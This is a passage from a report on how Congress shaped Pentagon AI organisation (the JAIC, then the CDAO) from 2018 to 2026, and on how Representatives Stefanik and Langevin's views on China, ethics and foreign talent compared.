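The requirement for a direct line to the Deputy Secretary would lapse after two years unless the Deputy decided to keep it and notified Congress at least 30 days before it expired. The draft had also placed the department's coordinated AI activities inside the JAIC, but the final act had the Secretary divide AI responsibilities among several officials. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* notes that this gave the Secretary more freedom.

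The act made the center stronger in other ways. It let the director buy up to $75 million of AI technology a year, according to Inside Global Tech (2021), which partly provided the faster purchasing that Deasy had wanted in 2018. The twice-yearly report now had to cover technical standards and the later careers of service members who had worked at the JAIC. The Pentagon also had to assess whether it had enough expertise to ensure that the AI it bought was "ethically and responsibly developed."

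The act addressed access to data within the Pentagon. It gave the Secretary 180 days to issue regulations that would let the JAIC's director find, use and share the services' data and models, and it required the official in charge of AI to make usage agreements with each service. Langevin had asked in 2018 whether the Pentagon owned its data, and the act's AI subtitle did not settle that question.

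The subtitle also did not give the JAIC the authority to declassify data, which Work had recommended when Stefanik asked him how to make more data available. Work recalled that Project Maven had stalled because the video it needed for training was classified as secret. He had asked what the consequences of declassifying the video would be, and doing so turned out to be easy and to reveal nothing important. He wanted both the JAIC and the chief data officer to have that authority.

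### What outside reviewers found, and what replaced the JAIC

RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, reviewed the department's AI efforts in 2019 and concluded that the JAIC had a broad mandate but lacked the authority, resources and knowledge of other offices' work needed to fulfill it. Deasy had described much the same gap in his written statement a year earlier. Changing the director's boss could not close the gap by itself, because the services still controlled most of the money.

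The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in early 2022 that the Pentagon's inventory listed at least 685 AI projects. This was more than three years after Stefanik had asked about the hundreds of existing projects. The count was not yet dependable, and the office recommended improvements to the way the department compiled it.

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the JAIC with its data and digital services offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head also reported to the Deputy Secretary. The merger came before the two-year period in the 2021 act had ended. Combining AI with data made sense, since data had come up so often at the 2018 hearing, but the JAIC's work then had to compete for attention inside a bigger organization.

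The CDAO reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In 2018 the Senate had wanted that under secretary to coordinate AI, and Stefanik's draft would have had the same official set up its proposed council.

Congress has since returned to Work's idea of a group of senior officials. The compromise text of the fiscal year 2026 defense act required a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026, led by the Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the head of the CDAO would be one of the committee's many members.

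Members who want to change how the Pentagon manages AI still try to amend Section 238. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would put the head of the CDAO in charge of activities under that section. The office would also prepare for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields. Its work would cover AI systems that act autonomously or deceive people, and the theft of advanced models. The 2021 provisions on the JAIC did not mention these subjects. The proposal also called for a full assessment of the CDAO's performance, including any "specific deficiencies" in its structure, staff and coordination with other agencies.

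## What did each of them say about AI, and where did they differ?

Stefanik and Langevin mostly agreed in their public statements about AI from 2018 to early 2021. Both wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and both thought data and federally funded research would help decide which country led. Stefanik spoke more about changing the military, and Langevin more about open research and foreign talent. They disagreed most clearly in September 2021, when Stefanik voted against a plan she and Langevin had introduced 15 months earlier to admit foreign scientists.

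### China's technology plans

The subcommittee's first hearing of 2018, on January 9, was about China's work on AI and other new technologies. Both opening statements are in the House Armed Services Committee's *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (2019). Stefanik said that China was increasing its research spending "at an alarming pace", keeping foreign firms out of its market and collecting data on a huge scale. She said that, on current trends, China would hold about 30 percent of the world's data by 2030, the year by which its government planned to dominate AI. But she said Chinese dominance was "not a foregone conclusion." She wanted the Pentagon's new research chief to be the "prime mover" of change at the Pentagon, which fits her later proposal to have that official set up an AI council.

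Langevin was worried too. He called AI, cyber tools, directed energy and hypersonic weapons "absolute game changers" and said the United States had to keep its superiority in them. But he wanted a strategy that built up American technology in general, not one that "simply attempts to counter one country's activities." He also wanted the country to keep sharing and collaborating with scientists abroad.

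Stefanik made a similar point on January 28 in an article for The Washington Times (2018). "In the end, this is not about China," she wrote, but about what the United States could do to improve its own technology. She called data "the new currency" and argued that China's vision for the internet depended more on control than on democratic values. The article did not discuss scientific collaboration with other countries, so it does not show whether she agreed with Langevin about that.

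### Stefanik's case for the Commission

When Stefanik introduced her bill in March 2018, she said that AI would probably "touch every aspect of our lives", according to the Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018). She wanted the United States to become the global leader in AI for the sake of both its economy and its security. She said in FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits* that the commission would "identify our nation's AI needs" and recommend a direction.

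Stefanik's bill set aside no money for AI research. The White House had proposed cutting non-defense research and development by more than 19 percent, according to Nextgov's *How Much Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten National Security?* In January, Stefanik had criticized Congress's budgeting, saying that China's leaders understood how advanced technology led to economic growth and that Americans might need to relearn this during their fights over automatic spending cuts and stopgap budgets.

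### Was the United States falling behind?

At the hearing on December 11, 2018, Stefanik told Lisa Porter, the Pentagon research official, that she was "deeply concerned" by repeated headlines predicting an American defeat in AI. She read figures from an article in *Foreign Policy*. The article reported that private investors in North America had put $15 billion to $23 billion into AI in 2016, more than ten times what the U.S. government spent on unclassified AI programs. It also reported that China claimed more than 20 percent of the field's patents and planned to build an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Stefanik asked whether the United States was already behind and, if so, how far.

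"Right now we are actually ahead," Porter replied, but added that the country was in danger of losing its lead. Stefanik interrupted to ask how anyone could measure that. Porter pointed to the researchers at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. She said that two federal agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, had kept funding AI for decades, even during the "AI winters" when interest collapsed. She also said American companies were good at turning research into products. According to Porter, China had recognized this and was now investing heavily in its own universities and start-ups.

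This explained why the United States might be ahead but did not really measure its lead. It agreed with the January testimony of Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who told the subcommittee that China was second to the United States in AI. He testified that China had published more papers than the United States since 2014 on deep learning, an important branch of AI, and that the United States still had more AI patents, though China's total was growing faster. Stefanik's figures did not show that the country was losing either, since the private investment was a North American strength and the $150 billion was only a target. The trend was a better reason to worry, and Porter agreed with her about that.

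Both members called data the "fuel" for AI at the hearing, and Stefanik spoke of a "race for data." Porter warned against treating it only as a race to collect and label more. She said China had set up workplaces where people labeled data for AI systems, and the United States needed algorithms that could learn from less data. When Langevin asked her to say more, she described a DARPA program that had made 16 awards of about $1 million each within 90 days of announcing the idea. The researchers would try to build some physics into machine learning so that systems would need less data and be less fragile, according to the House Armed Services Committee transcript.

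Langevin argued that AI would help the country "maintain its technological edge." To do that, he urged the Pentagon to work more closely with universities and companies and make better use of federal laboratories. He was as interested in combat as Stefanik was. In January he had praised efforts to ensure American troops were never sent "into a fair fight", and in December he asked how AI could help forces operate far from home, where they could not count on the signals and infrastructure they trained with.

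### How much should the military change?

Stefanik's most ambitious argument was that AI had to be "transformative". She made it at the Commission's first full meeting in 2019 and repeated it to the subcommittee on September 17, 2020. If AI did not fundamentally change how the military operated, whom it employed and what it spent money on, she said, "then we are failing to embrace this new technology to its fullest."

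She gave two recent demonstrations as examples. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight contest, an algorithm from a small Maryland company decisively beat an experienced Air Force pilot in a virtual dogfight. In the second, a high-speed projectile shot down a cruise missile with help from a battle management system that used AI. Both were good evidence of what AI might do, but war is much harder than a simulator or a planned test. Her standard was also weak because it judged the Pentagon by how much it changed, and an organization can change a great deal without getting better.

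At the March 2021 hearing on the Commission's final report, Stefanik said that the Pentagon "must be willing to take on risk" and that Congress should support it. She had just said that resources were limited and that Congress must consider the future of systems without AI, so she seems to have meant risks with money and existing weapons.

Stefanik also said at that hearing that China would achieve superiority within a decade if the United States did not solve its organizational and investment problems by 2025. This was a little more definite than the report she was summarizing. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the other subcommittee at the hearing, quoted its statement that China had the "might, the talent, and ambition" to take the lead. Langevin gave no deadline in his opening statement, but he too warned that potential adversaries were already investing heavily in AI.

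### Ethics and human oversight

In September 2020 Stefanik said that rules for using AI were as important as the technical demonstrations. She asked for standards, ethical principles, accountability and an "appropriate level of human oversight", which she said would be critical to winning the public's trust.

Langevin talked about ethics more in terms of national values. At the same hearing he listed ethical requirements for "responsible American-built AI" among the issues the Commission was working on. The following March he singled out its recommendations on building and using AI in ways that respect human rights. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, he said this "is what sets our Nation apart".

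These reasons are compatible with each other and with competing against China. Eric Schmidt, the Commission's chair, told the subcommittee in 2020 that the commissioners had discussed ethics partly because they wanted to win in a way "compatible with American values."

Stefanik did not say how much human oversight would be appropriate, which is the hardest part of the question when the system is a weapon. Schmidt was more specific, testifying that people fundamentally did not want weapons that fire without human intervention. Lynch raised autonomous weapons in March 2021, saying that Russia and China did not struggle with the same moral restrictions on them. Neither Stefanik nor Langevin mentioned such weapons in their opening statements at those two hearings, though short statements don't cover everything a member thinks. Most of the dangers they described involved adversaries using AI against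 the United States.

### The race for talent

Langevin's most distinctive theme was talent. He told the September 2020 hearing that the openness of university research could clash with the Pentagon's need for secrecy, but that a free society also let the United States "innovate faster than our great power competitors." He said federal money for basic research had turned American universities into a "talent acquisition program" for the whole economy. "Great power competition is also a race for talent," he said, and he used almost the same words in March 2021.

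His first question to Schmidt was about limits on foreign students and workers, which he thought "play right into China's hands." Schmidt replied that Chinese graduate students had worked on a surprising number of the best papers produced in the United States, and that American research would suffer without them. He said he would rather the most talented people start companies in America than go home and start ones that would cause Congress trouble in a decade.

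Langevin and Stefanik had already proposed a partial remedy. In June 2020 they introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Innovation Pathway Act* (2020), which would have given selected foreign experts a route to permanent residence. To qualify, a person had to meet one of three conditions:

- work for an American employer on technology that supported national security
- do research at an American university with Defense Department funding
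- have expertise that would advance technologies the Pentagon considered critical

The Secretary of Defense would also have to confirm in writing that admitting the person was essential to work on critical technologies or otherwise served national security. The Pentagon would choose candidates competitively, and the government would process any security clearances they needed. The program would admit up to 100 experts in fiscal year 2021, plus their spouses and children, and the limit would rise by 100 a year to 500. Each applicant would pay an extra $2,000 fee, a quarter of which would fund scholarships for science and technology students.

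In the announcement of their bill, Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Introduce Legislation to Retain Top Talent for National Security* (2020), Langevin said that much of the talent trained in America left "because there are few options to remain." Stefanik said that the country needed to "attract and retain the top minds all over the world." On this evidence, they fully agreed. Later that year, a House Armed Services task force on the future of defense recommended supporting the bill, according to IFP, a think tank.

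The bill was a modest response to the problem Langevin had described to Schmidt. It might have kept some exceptional researchers in the country, but it would not have removed restrictions on the much larger number of foreign students. At the September hearing he suggested starting with only 10 people, although the bill allowed for 100, so he may have been describing a reduced version. The selection process was a sensible precaution, since Porter had warned in 2018 that China used a recruitment program to obtain American technology, legally and illegally.

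### Stefanik's vote in 2021

In March 2021 Stefanik was still citing the bill, and said that she and Langevin were "committed to solving this talent deficit." On September 23 Langevin offered an amendment to the fiscal year 2022 defense bill that would admit "essential scientists and technical experts" (Bill Sponsor, *House Amendment 121 to House Bill 4350*, 2021). The House adopted it by 225 votes to 187. Stefanik voted no, according to the Congressional Record (2021).

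Stefanik was absent that day and voted by proxy through Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, as House rules allowed during the pandemic. A proxy had to follow the absent member's instructions, so the vote was probably not a mistake. The record contains no reason for her vote. Party loyalty is the most likely explanation, because Stefanik had joined the Republican leadership in May and her party opposed the amendment by 186 votes to 15, as ProPublica's *House Vote 286* shows. She may also have objected to something in the new text. Later that day she voted to pass the whole defense bill, which included Langevin's amendment.

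Langevin offered the proposal again, apparently in January 2022, as an amendment to another large bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-31*). That July the House added it to the next year's defense bill by 226 votes to 201, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 279 to House Bill 7900* (2022). In a floor speech reproduced by Vote Smart, a speaker who was almost certainly Langevin argued for having "the brightest minds in the world working for us" and not for adversaries.

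### What they have said since

Stefanik's recent statements about universities are mostly about spying. In March 2026 she wrote that they had become "soft targets for foreign espionage" and that faculty and staff were ignoring the threat. She introduced a Stanford student who, she said, had faced surveillance by the Chinese Communist Party, and she accused the university of ignoring it. She also cited Chinese nationals connected to the University of Michigan who, she said, had tried to smuggle biological materials into the country. Votewiser's *Elise M. Stefanik NY Republican Representative* includes these posts and lists two bills she introduced that April to restrict federal research awards to certain universities.

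Someone can support both these measures and the 2020 bill, because a government can welcome carefully chosen scientists and still investigate spies. But the emphasis is very different. In 2020 Stefanik treated foreign researchers as people the United States should try to keep, while in 2026 she described universities as "gateways for our adversaries."

She has also stayed interested in military hardware. In April 2026 she introduced the American Security Robotics Act, and she wrote that she had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about making more drones in the United States, after leading an effort to ban Chinese ones. Neither her Votewiser posts from March to May 2026 nor the titles of the bills listed there since June 2025 mention frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. This is a small sample, and she may have discussed them elsewhere.

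Langevin left Congress in January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so nearly everything he said about AI as a congressman came before chatbots were widely used.
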